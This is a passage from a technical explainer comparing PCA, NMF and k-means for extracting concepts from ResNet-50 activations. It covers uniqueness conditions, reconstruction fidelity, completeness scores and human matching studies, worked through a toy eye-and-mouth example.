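In the example, the mean is $\mu = (1.25, 1.25, 2.5)$, which is 1.25 times "eye plus mouth". Subtracting it happens to leave the two directions unchanged, but the third image, which contains an eye and a mouth, now scores −0.25 on "eye plus mouth" because it contains less of them than average. Under centred PCA, a negative score means a below-average amount, and a score of zero means an average amount rather than none.

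The mean acts as an extra vector that PCA can use without counting it as a concept. Centred PCA with $k$ concepts therefore fits at least as well as the SVD with $k$, but never better than the SVD with $k+1$. Zhang and colleagues give the lack of this bias term as one reason NMF reconstructs less accurately. The advantage is probably small when $k$ is 20 or more, but it could be large with only a few concepts, because the mean of a layer with non-negative activations is usually far from zero.

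Centring can also make the directions unstable. It reduces the eigenvalues from 42 and 4 to 4.5 and 4, so the two directions explain almost equal shares of the variance, and modest changes to the data could swap or blend them. This may help explain PCA's instability, which is otherwise surprising because PCA is the only one of the three methods that doesn't depend on a starting point. When Fel and colleagues refitted each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, the instability at the last layer of ResNet-50 was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

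### NMF

NMF has no direct solution. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describes the scheme that nearly all algorithms follow:

1. Choose $k$ and fill $U$ and $V$ with non-negative starting values.
2. Keep $V$ fixed and improve $U$, without letting any entry become negative.
3. Keep $U$ fixed and improve $V$ in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error barely falls.

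Steps 2 and 3 are non-negative least squares problems, which are convex and have no misleading local minima. The most popular way of improving $U$ is the multiplicative update

$$U \leftarrow U \circ \frac{AV}{UV^{\top}V},$$

in which the multiplication $\circ$ and the division work entry by entry, and $V$ has a matching formula. If an entry of $U$ is too small, the ratio is above 1 and the entry grows. If it is too large, the ratio is below 1 and the entry shrinks. No entry can become negative, as every factor is non-negative. The drawback is that an entry which reaches zero stays at zero, even when raising it would reduce the error. One repair is to reset such entries to a small positive number.

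#### Dependence on the starting point

Each step is convex, but the joint problem in $U$ and $V$ is not, and finding the best NMF is NP-hard in general. Fel and colleagues write in *CRAFT* that alternating the two steps eventually reaches a local minimum. Gillis makes a weaker claim, that standard algorithms are at best guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where the error is flat to first order. The simple multiplicative updates don't guarantee even that.

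Two NMF runs with different starting values can end with different concepts and different errors. The widely used scikit-learn implementation starts from a randomised SVD, which makes repeated runs more likely to agree. This agreement is weak evidence that the concepts are right, because the runs started from nearly the same values. Comparing runs started from several random matrices is a stricter test.

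#### Dependence on the number of concepts

The choice of $k$ matters more for NMF than for PCA. Zhang and colleagues note that when $k$ increases, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds a new one, while NMF readjusts all of them. For the four images, both methods return the direction $(1,1,2)$, "eye plus mouth", when $k = 1$. With $k = 2$, PCA keeps this direction and adds "eye minus mouth", but NMF replaces it with separate directions for the eye and the mouth. With $k = 3$, there is one concept too many, and NMF could return the eye, the mouth and the whole face. It could then describe the third image either as a face or as an eye and a mouth.

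A "face" concept may appear at one value of $k$ and not at the next. This isn't necessarily an error, but neither set should be described as the definitive list of the network's concepts. Gillis names three common ways to choose $k$: trying several values, looking for the point where the singular values of the data become small, and asking experts how many components to expect. The third is hard to apply to a hidden layer because nobody knows in advance how many concepts it contains.

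#### Scoring a new image

Scores for new images come from non-negative least squares with $V$ fixed, as in CRAFT. These scores are the lengths of the projections onto the concepts, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, only if the concepts are perpendicular, and NMF's usually aren't. The first image, $(2,0,2)$, contains no mouth, but its dot product with $m$ is 2 because eyes and mouths share the third channel. Least squares fits all concepts jointly, so it attributes the third channel to the eye and gives the mouth a score of zero.

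Under NMF, concepts can be present in different amounts and occur together, but they can't cancel one another. If an image has a zero in some channel, an exact reconstruction can't use any concept that is positive there, so NMF tends to find concepts that have few non-zero channels and combine freely. In the classic demonstration, recounted by Gillis, NMF with 49 components finds features such as eyes, noses, moustaches and lips in 2,429 small grey photographs of faces. The columns of the matrix in that experiment are pixels, so a component with few non-zero entries is a part of the picture, whereas in a hidden layer the columns are channels, and a concept with few active channels doesn't necessarily correspond to a visible part.

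NMF's scores are also less sparse than sometimes described. On the last layer of ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found that 44% of NMF's scores were zero, compared with 95% for k-means, where one concept in 20 is active, and none for PCA. With 20 concepts, an average row of NMF scores has about 11 active, which is a lot for a person to take in.

### Why NMF finds the eye and the mouth

For the four images, NMF can reach an error of zero with

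$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\ 0&2\\ 1&1\\ 2&2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1\\ 0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of $V^{\top}$ is the eye and the second is the mouth. For example, the last row of the product is $2\,(1,0,1) + 2\,(0,1,1) = (2,2,4)$. PCA's error is also zero, but the two explanations differ because the eye and mouth are the only pair of non-negative concepts that fits.

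To see why, note that all four images lie in the plane spanned by $e$ and $m$. Two concepts that rebuild them exactly must lie in the same plane, so each has the form

$$\alpha e + \beta m = (\alpha,\ \beta,\ \alpha+\beta).$$

The first two entries can't be negative, so neither can $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and every possible concept is a mixture of eye and mouth. The first image is pure eye, so its second channel is zero. If both concepts contained some mouth, combining them would make that channel positive, and without negative scores nothing could cancel it. One concept must therefore be pure eye. By the same argument for the second image, the other must be pure mouth. The concepts can then only be swapped or rescaled, for example by doubling $e$ and halving its scores, and neither change affects what they mean.

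Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, state that an exact factorisation with two concepts is unique if and only if, in both $U$ and $V$, each column has a positive entry in a row where the other column has a zero. The example meets this condition in $U$ because the first image has eyes and no mouth and the second has a mouth and no eyes. It also meets it in $V$ because the first channel belongs to the eye and the second to the mouth.

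The methods also differ when a new image doesn't fit the concepts. Suppose an image has activations $(3,0,1)$, which lie outside the plane of $e$ and $m$. Ordinary least squares gives coefficients of 2.33 for the eye concept and −0.67 for the mouth concept. NMF doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it gives 2 for the eye and 0 for the mouth.

| Method | Concepts found | Squared error on the four images | Reconstruction of (3, 0, 1) | Squared error |
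|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 4) | 4 | (1, 1, 2) | 6 |
| PCA | (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0) | 0 | (2.33, −0.67, 1.67) | 1.33 |
| NMF | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |

PCA's reconstruction is the closest, as expected, but it contains a negative activation. A ReLU layer never outputs negative values, so the head $g$ would receive an input unlike any it was trained on.

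#### What the example takes for granted

The example suits NMF in several ways that real activations may not. The images are noiseless sums of non-negative ingredients, and the analyst chose the right number of concepts. The images also vary in strength, which makes k-means perform worse. If each image had contained either an eye or a mouth, always at about the same strength, k-means would have found both.

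More importantly, the data include an image with only eyes and an image with only a mouth. Suppose these were replaced with $(3,1,4)$ (three parts eye and one part mouth) and $(1,3,4)$ (the reverse). NMF could still return $e$ and $m$, but it could equally return these two new images, because the weak face is a quarter of their sum and the strong face is half of it. Both answers have zero error, but one describes the network in terms of eyes and mouths and the other in terms of two kinds of face.

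Each feature also has a channel to itself. Suppose instead that eyes excited the mouth channel a little and the true concepts were $(2,1,3)$ and $(1,2,3)$. NMF could still return $e$ and $m$, although neither would be a concept of the network and no image would contain either one alone.

### When the solution is unique

With more than two concepts, there is no known condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the factorisation to be unique. Gillis gives an example in which four images have the activations $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and the analyst asks for three concepts. One exact solution takes the first three images as the concepts and describes the fourth as half of each. Another takes the three channels as the concepts and uses the activations themselves as scores. The fourth image is a blend of three two-channel patterns in the first solution, but a combination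 of three separate single-channel concepts in the second. Both solutions rebuild the same $A$, so neither reconstruction error nor a penalty for changing the network's predictions can distinguish them.

#### Concepts that always occur together

One necessary condition is especially relevant to photographs. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a factorisation can't be unique if one concept is present in every row where another is present. Suppose that every row with a mouth also has eyes. Let $u_e$ and $u_m$ be the columns of scores. Then for a small enough $\varepsilon > 0$,

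$$u_e e^{\top} + u_m m^{\top} = (u_e - \varepsilon u_m)\,e^{\top} + u_m\,(m + \varepsilon e)^{\top}.$$

The right-hand side adds a little of the eye to the mouth concept and lowers the eye scores to compensate. Nothing becomes negative and the reconstruction is the same, so NMF can return a "mouth" that is partly an eye. This should be a common problem for rows that cover a whole image, because parts of the same object often appear together, particularly when all the images come from one class. It should be less common for small crops and single positions, which are more likely to contain one part without the other.

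#### Conditions that guarantee a single answer

The simplest sufficient condition for a unique factorisation is that $U$ and $V$ are both separable. $U$, the matrix of scores, is separable if every concept occurs alone in at least one row. Researchers who analyse satellite images call this the pure-pixel assumption, because it requires a pixel of pure grass, a pixel of pure road, and so on for each material. $V$ is separable if each concept has a channel that no other concept uses.

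Both halves are necessary for that guarantee, but summaries sometimes mention only one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that NMF's solution is unique under assumptions such as separability, which they explain as each feature appearing in at least one sufficiently pure example. Gillis's four images show that pure examples aren't enough to make the solution of ordinary NMF unique, because a second solution exists even though each of the three concepts has an image to itself in the first. However, if an analyst is willing to assume that pure examples exist, specialised algorithms can search for them directly and solve the problem efficiently, even with some noise.

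Separability in both factors is a strong requirement, and Gillis and Rajkó say that most data sets don't meet it. The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker. If each row's scores are drawn as an arrow in a space with one axis per concept, separability requires some arrows to lie exactly along each axis. The scattered condition only requires the arrows to spread out widely enough that the cone they span contains a particular round cone, one that touches every face of the non-negative region. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the rows then don't have to include pure examples. If both $U$ and $V$ meet the condition, along with a technical requirement that excludes borderline cases, the solution is unique. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general.

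These theorems concern exact factorisations, but factorising a real activation matrix always leaves some error, so they can guide an analysis but cannot guarantee its result. They suggest that zeros in $A$ help determine the factorisation. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so each zero rules out some combinations of concepts and channels. ICE's rows should contain many zeros because of the ReLU, whereas CRAFT's averages are zero only where a channel is zero across the whole crop. CRAFT's solutions may therefore be less tightly determined than ICE's, although none of these works tests this.

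Individual concepts can be unique even when the full factorisation isn't. Gillis and Rajkó give conditions under which a single column of $U$ or $V$ is the same in every exact solution, and an algorithm that checks for such columns. For a person reading an explanation, checking individual columns is more useful than checking the whole factorisation, since a few important concepts may be well determined. The usual way to reduce non-uniqueness in practice is to add a preference for sparse factors, which narrows the range of solutions but makes the result depend on how strong the preference is.

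### Layers with negative activations

NMF can't be applied to a layer that produces negative numbers. This rules it out for many newer image models, but not for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whose stages end in a ReLU. Because of this limit, Barez and colleagues call classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations, which is too broad. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on four of the newer models, ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and ViT, and replaced NMF with semi-NMF and convex-NMF, two related methods that accept negative input.

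Semi-NMF keeps the scores non-negative but lets the concepts have any sign:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ V}\ \lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2 .$$

The algorithm alternates as before, except that $V$ now comes from ordinary least squares. A new image still requires non-negative least squares. A concept can lower some channels and raise others, but an image cannot contain a negative amount of it. Semi-NMF is also a loose form of clustering in which a row can belong to several groups to different degrees. It becomes k-means if each row of $U$ is restricted to a single 1, with zeros elsewhere. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues say that NMF becomes k-means when $V$ is orthogonal, but the constraint belongs on $U$, which holds the assignments.

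Dropping the sign constraint on $V$ leaves the factorisation only weakly constrained. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) shows that any approximation with $k-1$ unrestricted directions can be converted into a semi-NMF with $k$ concepts and the same error. For example, a large enough triangle encloses any set of points in a plane, and every point is then a non-negative mixture of the corners. The best semi-NMF with $k$ concepts therefore has an error no higher than that of the SVD with $k-1$ directions.

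For non-negative data the result is stronger. In almost all cases one can transform the SVD with $k$ directions into a semi-NMF with no additional error. The constraint then has no effect on the fit, and Gillis and Kumar ask whether semi-NMF of non-negative data makes sense at all. In the example, the concepts $2e - m = (2,-1,1)$ and $2m - e = (-1,2,1)$ also rebuild every image with non-negative scores. The first image is $\tfrac{4}{3}(2,-1,1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1,2,1) = (2,0,2)$, so an image with only eyes contains both concepts. Any pair of directions that encloses the data would work, so the argument for singling out the eye and the mouth no longer applies.

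Gillis and Kumar's construction also produces poor scores. It usually gives each concept a score of zero in just one row, so nearly every concept is present in nearly every image. They suggest adding a sparsity requirement to make the factors more meaningful. Convex-NMF instead builds each concept as a weighted sum of rows of $A$, with non-negative weights, which prevents the concepts from falling far outside the data as the two above do.

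When the activations have mixed signs, semi-NMF is harder, and its result again depends on the starting point. It is NP-hard even for a single concept, whereas ordinary NMF with one concept is easy, and for some matrices no best solution exists because any solution can be improved. Gillis and Kumar compared four ways of starting the algorithm on synthetic matrices with 100 rows and 200 columns. On mixed-sign matrices whose structure allowed semi-NMF to match the SVD, with 80 components and 100 iterations, random starts ended on average 5.5% above the minimum possible error and k-means starts 1.9% above it, while the SVD-based start reached that minimum. On matrices of pure noise with 20 components, the random and k-means starts did slightly better than the SVD-based one. Gillis and Kumar recommend trying the SVD-based start first, but also the others when $k$ is small, as it usually is in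 concept extraction.

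## How much of the activations and predictions survives

Replacing $A$ with $UV^{\top}$ usually loses information in both the activations and the class scores that the head $g$ computes from them. Both losses tend to shrink as $k$ grows, but not necessarily at the same rate.

### The inversion test

Zhang and colleagues measure the loss in the class scores by running the factorisation backwards. They fit the concepts on training images, then compute the scores of new images with $V$ fixed and feed the rebuilt activations to the head $g$. For PCA, they add back the mean first. They compare the resulting outputs with the original ones in two ways. Write $A_i$ for the activations of image $i$, $\hat{A}_i$ for the rebuilt ones and $n$ for the number of images. The first measure is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same:

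$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{ i : \arg\max_c g_c(\hat{A}_i) = \arg\max_c g_c(A_i) \Big\}.$$

The second is the relative error of the score of one class $c$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{score}} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert g_c(A_i) - g_c(\hat{A}_i)\rvert}{\sum_i \lvert g_c(A_i)\rvert + \epsilon}.$$

The label measure changes only when the top class changes, and it counts a swap between two nearly tied classes as a complete failure. The score error also reflects smaller changes, but it is computed for one class at a time, so it can stay low even when another class's score rises above that class's score.

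At the last layer of ResNet-50, the class score splits exactly into a part that the concepts explain and a part that they miss. If $\bar{u}_j$ is the average score of concept $j$ over the 49 positions, $v_j$ is its CAV and $\bar{r}$ is the average of what the concepts fail to rebuild, then

$$g_c(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{u}_j\,(v_j \cdot w_c) + \bar{r}\cdot w_c + b_c .$$

The inversion test detects the middle term. An explanation could also list this term alongside the concepts to show users how much of the score the concepts don't account for.

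### A small activation error with a large output error

The four images of eyes and mouths show how much the two kinds of loss can differ. K-means with two centroids rebuilt them with a squared error of 4 out of 46, or 8.7%. It replaced images 1 and 2 with a weak face, $(1,1,2)$, and reproduced the other two exactly. The table gives the class scores before and after reconstruction for two possible linear heads without a bias.

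| Image | Activations | Rebuilt | Score with head (2, 1, 0) | Score with head (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 4 → 3 | 2 → 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 2 → 3 | −2 → 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 4) | (2, 2, 4) | 6 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| Relative error | | | 2/15 = 13% | 4/4 = 100% |

The reconstruction preserves the sum of the first two channels in every image and erases the difference between them. The scores of the head $(2,1,0)$ barely change because they depend mostly on the sum, but none of the score of the head $(1,-1,0)$ survives, since it depends only on the difference.

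A head of the second kind arises whenever a network has to choose between two classes. Suppose the first channel is the score of one class and the second channel is the score of the other. The network originally puts image 1 in the first class and image 2 in the second, but after the reconstruction the two scores are equal for all four images. PCA without centring gives the same reconstruction as k-means if it keeps only one direction, because it discards "eye minus mouth" first.

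The example also shows that a bias can make the relative error misleadingly small. If the head $(1,-1,0)$ had a bias of 10, the four scores would be 12, 8, 10 and 10, and the error would fall from 100% to 4/40, or 10%, with the same concepts. Adding the same constant to every class score changes no prediction or probability, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows how much the score varies between images.

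#### When a small error is safe

For a linear head one can say exactly what the factorisation overlooks. Let $A$ have one row per image, and let $W$ be the matrix with one column of weights per class. The squared error summed over all class scores is

$$\lVert (A - UV^{\top})\,W \rVert_F^2 ,$$

whereas PCA, NMF and k-means minimise the same expression without $W$. The two agree for every possible error, up to a constant factor, only if the head is equally sensitive to all directions. ResNet-50's head isn't, because it ignores more than half of the dimensions.

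*FACE* adds that a head with large weights can turn a tiny activation error into a big change in the probabilities, and concludes that a low reconstruction error gives no control over predictions. That goes too far for a trained network, whose weights are fixed. The score of class $c$ can shift by at most $\lVert \bar{r} \rVert\,\lVert w_c \rVert$, and class $c$ keeps its lead over a rival $c'$ as long as the lead is larger than

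$$\lVert \bar{r} \rVert \, \lVert w_c - w_{c'} \rVert .$$

A small enough error therefore guarantees that the label stays the same. For image 1, the lead is 2 and both lengths are $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is also 2 and the reconstruction error is just large enough to produce a tie. The required accuracy depends on how close the decision was, which the factorisation doesn't take into account. In the *FACE* experiments, ordinary NMF changed some of a ResNet-34's correct predictions.

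Closely approximating the activations at an earlier layer gives less assurance that the predictions will be preserved. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that the nonlinear layers that follow can turn two nearly identical activations into very different outputs.

### Fidelity on ImageNet and on bird photographs

Zhang and colleagues ran the inversion test on the layer4 output of two ResNet-50 networks. One was a standard ImageNet classifier with an error rate of 23.85%. The other was a version fine-tuned to recognise the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, with an error rate of 15.81%. They used three methods to fit separate concepts for each of the 1,200 classes, and tried every value of $k$ from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. This required 36,000 factorisations, and the evaluation took about 1,000 hours of computing.

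PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF was close behind, though its gap to PCA widened as $k$ increased, and k-means was last. More concepts gave better fidelity. PCA was likely but not certain to rank first, because the Eckart-Young theorem applies to the activations and does not cover what the head does with them.

K-means came last even though this set-up is fairly favourable to it. Each of the 49 positions is assigned a centroid separately, so an image can be a mixture of several centroids after pooling. The baseline also clusters positions of the feature map instead of ACE's image segments, so the result applies to k-means as a factorisation and doesn't measure the fidelity of ACE as a whole.

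Two features of the design make it easier to score well on the label measure. The network's output could only be one of the top five classes, so the test would have missed a reconstruction that pushed some other class to the top. The concepts also came from one class at a time, so the test doesn't show how well a shared set would separate all 1,000 classes.

Zhang and colleagues also used the rebuilt activations directly for classification and compared the predictions with the true labels. With 30 or more concepts, PCA and NMF lost 2–5% in accuracy. Accuracy differs from fidelity because predictions that become wrong and predictions that become correct offset each other in accuracy, while both reduce fidelity. The drop in accuracy, in percentage points, is therefore a lower bound on the share of predicted labels that changed.

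They suggest that where faithful explanations matter more than the last few points of accuracy, one can replace the original model with the one that works from the rebuilt activations. The explanations then have perfect fidelity to the model in use. The proposal is sensible, but the original head still calculates the output, so Kumar and Ahuja's objection to the inversion test also applies here.

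The choice of method can matter much less on an easier task. The classifier in *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* recognised only 12 kinds of object, such as buses and sofas. Its accuracy was 99.5% originally and 99.25% with NMF, the weakest of the three methods. When classes are this easy to separate, even a crude reconstruction rarely changes the predicted class, so high accuracy is a poor measure of how much the concepts preserve.

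### Five measurements on three networks

Fel and colleagues (2023) compared PCA, k-means and NMF more broadly, using five measurements at the last layer of three networks. Each table cell lists results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, in that order, averaged over 10 ImageNet classes.

| Measurement | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
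| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

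#### Reconstruction error

The order is the same on all three networks, with NMF only 0.02 to 0.03 behind PCA and k-means 0.11 to 0.12 behind.

The errors are large. If relative error means, as its name suggests, the size of the error divided by the size of the activations, then its square is the share of the activations' squared size that is lost. For ResNet-50, that share is 29% with PCA, 32% with NMF and 44% with k-means. For MobileNetV2, it is more than half even with PCA.

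Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that most predictions survive. The two experiments differ in their images and numbers of concepts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of what the concepts miss has little effect on the top class. A small error can also have a large effect on the output. In the four-image example, the k-means error on the same scale is $\sqrt{4/46}$, or 0.29, which is lower than any error in the table, yet one of the two heads lost its entire output.

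#### Sparsity

The text and the table are inconsistent on sparsity. Fel and colleagues write that they compute the proportion of non-zero scores, $\lVert u \rVert_0 / k$, which is $1/k$ for k-means because it uses one concept per row by definition. The table lists 0.95 for k-means and 0.00 for PCA. If these were proportions of non-zero scores, k-means would use nearly all its concepts for every row and PCA would use none.

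The numbers make sense as the share of zeros, $1 - \lVert u \rVert_0 / k$. For k-means, this gives $1 - 1/k = 0.95$, which fits any $k$ from 19 to 22 after rounding, and 20 is the natural choice. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes* supports this reading, since it uses 20 concepts and reports the same 0.95 for k-means and 0.00 for PCA, with 0.63 for NMF. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), repeats the error by reprinting the comparison with its original wording. With 20 concepts, an average row of NMF scores has about 6 nonzero scores on EfficientNetV2, 7 on MobileNetV2 and 11 on ResNet-50.

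The reconstruction errors also reflect differences in sparsity. PCA may use all 20 concepts for every row and k-means only one, so PCA has far more freedom to fit the activations. A comparison at equal sparsity would be fairer. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues made such a comparison and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better than semi-NMF and convex-NMF but were less stable.

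#### Instability

Fel and colleagues measured instability by pairing each concept from one subset of the data with a concept from another, choosing the pairs that matched best overall, and computing the cosine similarity of each pair. Lower figures are better, so the table presumably shows cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity.

This measure penalises a mismatch more heavily for some methods than for others. The concepts of k-means and NMF have no negative entries here, so even unrelated ones tend to point in somewhat similar directions, whereas PCA's directions are perpendicular to each other. In the four-image example, the penalty for matching a concept to the wrong one would be 0 for k-means, 0.5 for NMF and 1 for PCA. The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary, so a direction that only changes sign would look completely different unless the comparison allows for this.

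Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe the general problem in *Ablating Archetypes*. When activations lie far from zero, all centroids share a large common part, the mean, and their cosine similarity mostly reflects it. Among k-means centroids for the image model DINOv2, the average similarity was 0.30, and it fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean. They were studying the stability of sparse autoencoders and didn't re-analyse Fel and colleagues' table. Subtracting the mean would probably shrink the gap between k-means and PCA too, but nobody can tell by how much without repeating the experiment.

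#### Do the rebuilt activations look real?

The last two measurements assess how closely the rebuilt activations resemble real ones. The distribution distance is the smallest average distance that the points in one set of activations must move to turn it into the other. Fel and colleagues label it FID, but it is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which uses a different formula from the usual FID. It can never exceed the average reconstruction error per row, because moving each rebuilt row back to its own original is one way of matching the two sets. It can be much smaller if the rebuilt rows have the right overall distribution but don't match their own originals.

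The out-of-distribution score measures how far a rebuilt row is from the nearest real one. PCA does worst on all three networks, as expected from a method that can produce negative activations, though by only 0.01 on MobileNetV2. Both measurements depend on the scale of a network's activations, so they can be compared only within a network.

A reconstruction can easily get a good out-of-distribution score even when it matches the wrong image. In the four-image example, both k-means centroids coincide with real images, so the score would be a perfect zero, even though images 1 and 2 are reconstructed as a different image. The score is still useful for checking that the head receives a plausible input.

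#### Is NMF the best compromise?

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance and use it for the rest of their work, but the table supports this less clearly than they say. On ResNet-50, k-means is sparser and more stable than NMF and ties with it on both measures of realism. NMF's only advantage is its lower reconstruction error, 0.57 against 0.66. Fel and colleagues argue that k-means distorts the distribution by collapsing the data to a few points, but it does clearly worse than both PCA and NMF only on MobileNetV2.

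Whether NMF is the better choice for ResNet-50 therefore depends on how much the extra reconstruction helps preserve the predictions. None of the five measurements tests this, because none involves running the head.

### Completeness

The inversion test insists on rebuilding the activations with $V^{\top}$. Yeh and colleagues ask a more lenient question: do the concept scores contain enough information to recover the right answer by any route? For each part of an image, they take the dot product of its activations with each concept, set values below a threshold to zero, and scale the resulting list to length one. Let $s(x)$ be all these scores for image $x$. A function $\psi$ then turns the scores back into activations, and the original head classifies the result. With $y$ for the true label and $a_r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

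$$\eta = \frac{\sup_{\psi}\, P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{c} g_{c}(\psi(s(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{c} g_{c}(A(x))\,\big] - a_r}.$$

The numerator uses the best $\psi$ that one can find. In practice, Yeh and colleagues trained a small neural network with 500 hidden units as $\psi$. A score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they are as accurate as the original network's. For example, Yeh and colleagues trained four concepts for a convolutional network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The completeness was 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

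Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and how much a single concept adds can depend entirely on which others are in the set. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its $m$ concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, then knowing all but one of them gives no information about the output, so their completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1.

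#### What a high score means

Because $\psi$ is flexible, completeness is a weak guide to which directions are the right concepts. If the scores were plain dot products, $\psi$ could recover the eye and the mouth from "eye plus mouth" and "eye minus mouth", so both pairs would be equally complete. The threshold puts PCA at a disadvantage because it changes image 2's negative score on "eye minus mouth" to zero, and the scaling then makes image 2 indistinguishable from image 3. PCA can therefore have low completeness because of how the scores treat negative values, even when its directions preserve everything.

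The formula also compares predictions with the true labels rather than the network's own output. Completeness could therefore reach 1 even if predictions from the concepts were wrong on different inputs from the network's, or exceed 1 if $\psi$ corrected some of the network's mistakes. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true label with the model's prediction, because its aim is to explain the model rather than the world. *ConSim*, which evaluates concept explanations of language models, lists completeness separately from the errors in activations and in logits.

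Feng and colleagues show that, for a single concept that is either present or absent and a model that outputs yes or no, the main term of the completeness score reduces to how well one can guess the model's output from the concept alone. Suppose the concept is present in half of the images, and the model outputs yes for all of those and for 20% of the rest. The best guess is yes when the concept is present and no when it is absent, which is right 90% of the time.

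Completeness measures whether concepts are sufficient for a prediction. It doesn't establish that they are necessary or that the network uses them. If every aeroplane in a dataset appears against the sky, a sky concept could be enough to predict "aeroplane" even if the network responds only to wings.

#### When PCA is the most complete

Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA gives the most complete concepts under conditions that they themselves call extremely stringent:

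- The head preserves distances, so two activations are exactly as far apart as their outputs.
- The network gives the correct class a probability of 1 on every validation image.
- Each image has a single row of activations.
- The scores are plain dot products without a threshold, and $\psi$ is linear.

The proof starts from the fact that PCA minimises the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. Because the head preserves distances, PCA also minimises the distance between the original and the rebuilt outputs. The network is always right, so the original outputs are the true labels, and PCA therefore minimises the distance between the rebuilt outputs and the labels. Even under these conditions, the result holds only for a version of completeness based on squared error, not for the accuracy-based score defined above.

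ResNet-50 on ImageNet doesn't meet the first two conditions. Changing the activations in some directions has no effect on its head's output, so the head can't preserve distances in general, and the network misclassifies almost a quarter of the validation images. PCA's lead in the inversion test is therefore an experimental finding about particular networks. PCA might not lead for a network whose decisions depend on directions in which the activations vary little.

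## Whether people understand the concepts

PCA preserved ResNet-50's predictions best, but none of those measurements involved showing a concept to a person. In experiments with people, participants try to recognise a concept in new images, name it, or predict the classifier's output. People have the most trouble recognising PCA's concepts. It is less clear whether concepts of any kind help people predict a classifier's output.

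### Matching a highlighted region to a concept

Zhang and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF by asking people to match part of an image to the right concept. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 157 completed the half-hour experiment. Each person was in one of nine groups, one for each pairing of a factorisation with a classifier. The three classifiers were ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, both trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on bird species.

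Zhang and colleagues built each question as follows:

1. Choose a class at random, factorise its activations with $k = 10$, and keep the five concepts with the highest weights for that class.
2. Pick one of the five at random as the correct answer.
3. Take a test image from the 10% in which that concept is strongest, and highlight the region where it is active.
4. Show this image next to the five concepts, each illustrated by five images with their own highlighted regions.

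Participants chose the concept that matched the highlighted region. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants also described each concept in one or two words. After five practice images and 15 test images, they filled in a survey about the explanations.

The table gives the averages for each group. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Classifier | Method | Matching accuracy | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
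|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4 ± 9.2% | 0.59 | 77.7% |
| | K-means | 66.3 ± 13.8% | 0.56 | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8 ± 5.9% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6 ± 18.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| | K-means | 44.8 ± 13.2% | 0.53 | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0 ± 8.6% | 0.49 | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | NMF | 81.1 ± 8.4% | 0.70 | 79.5% |
| | K-means | 78.6 ± 15.5% | 0.70 | 75.0% |
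| | PCA | 57.0 ± 11.6% | 0.59 | 61.1% |

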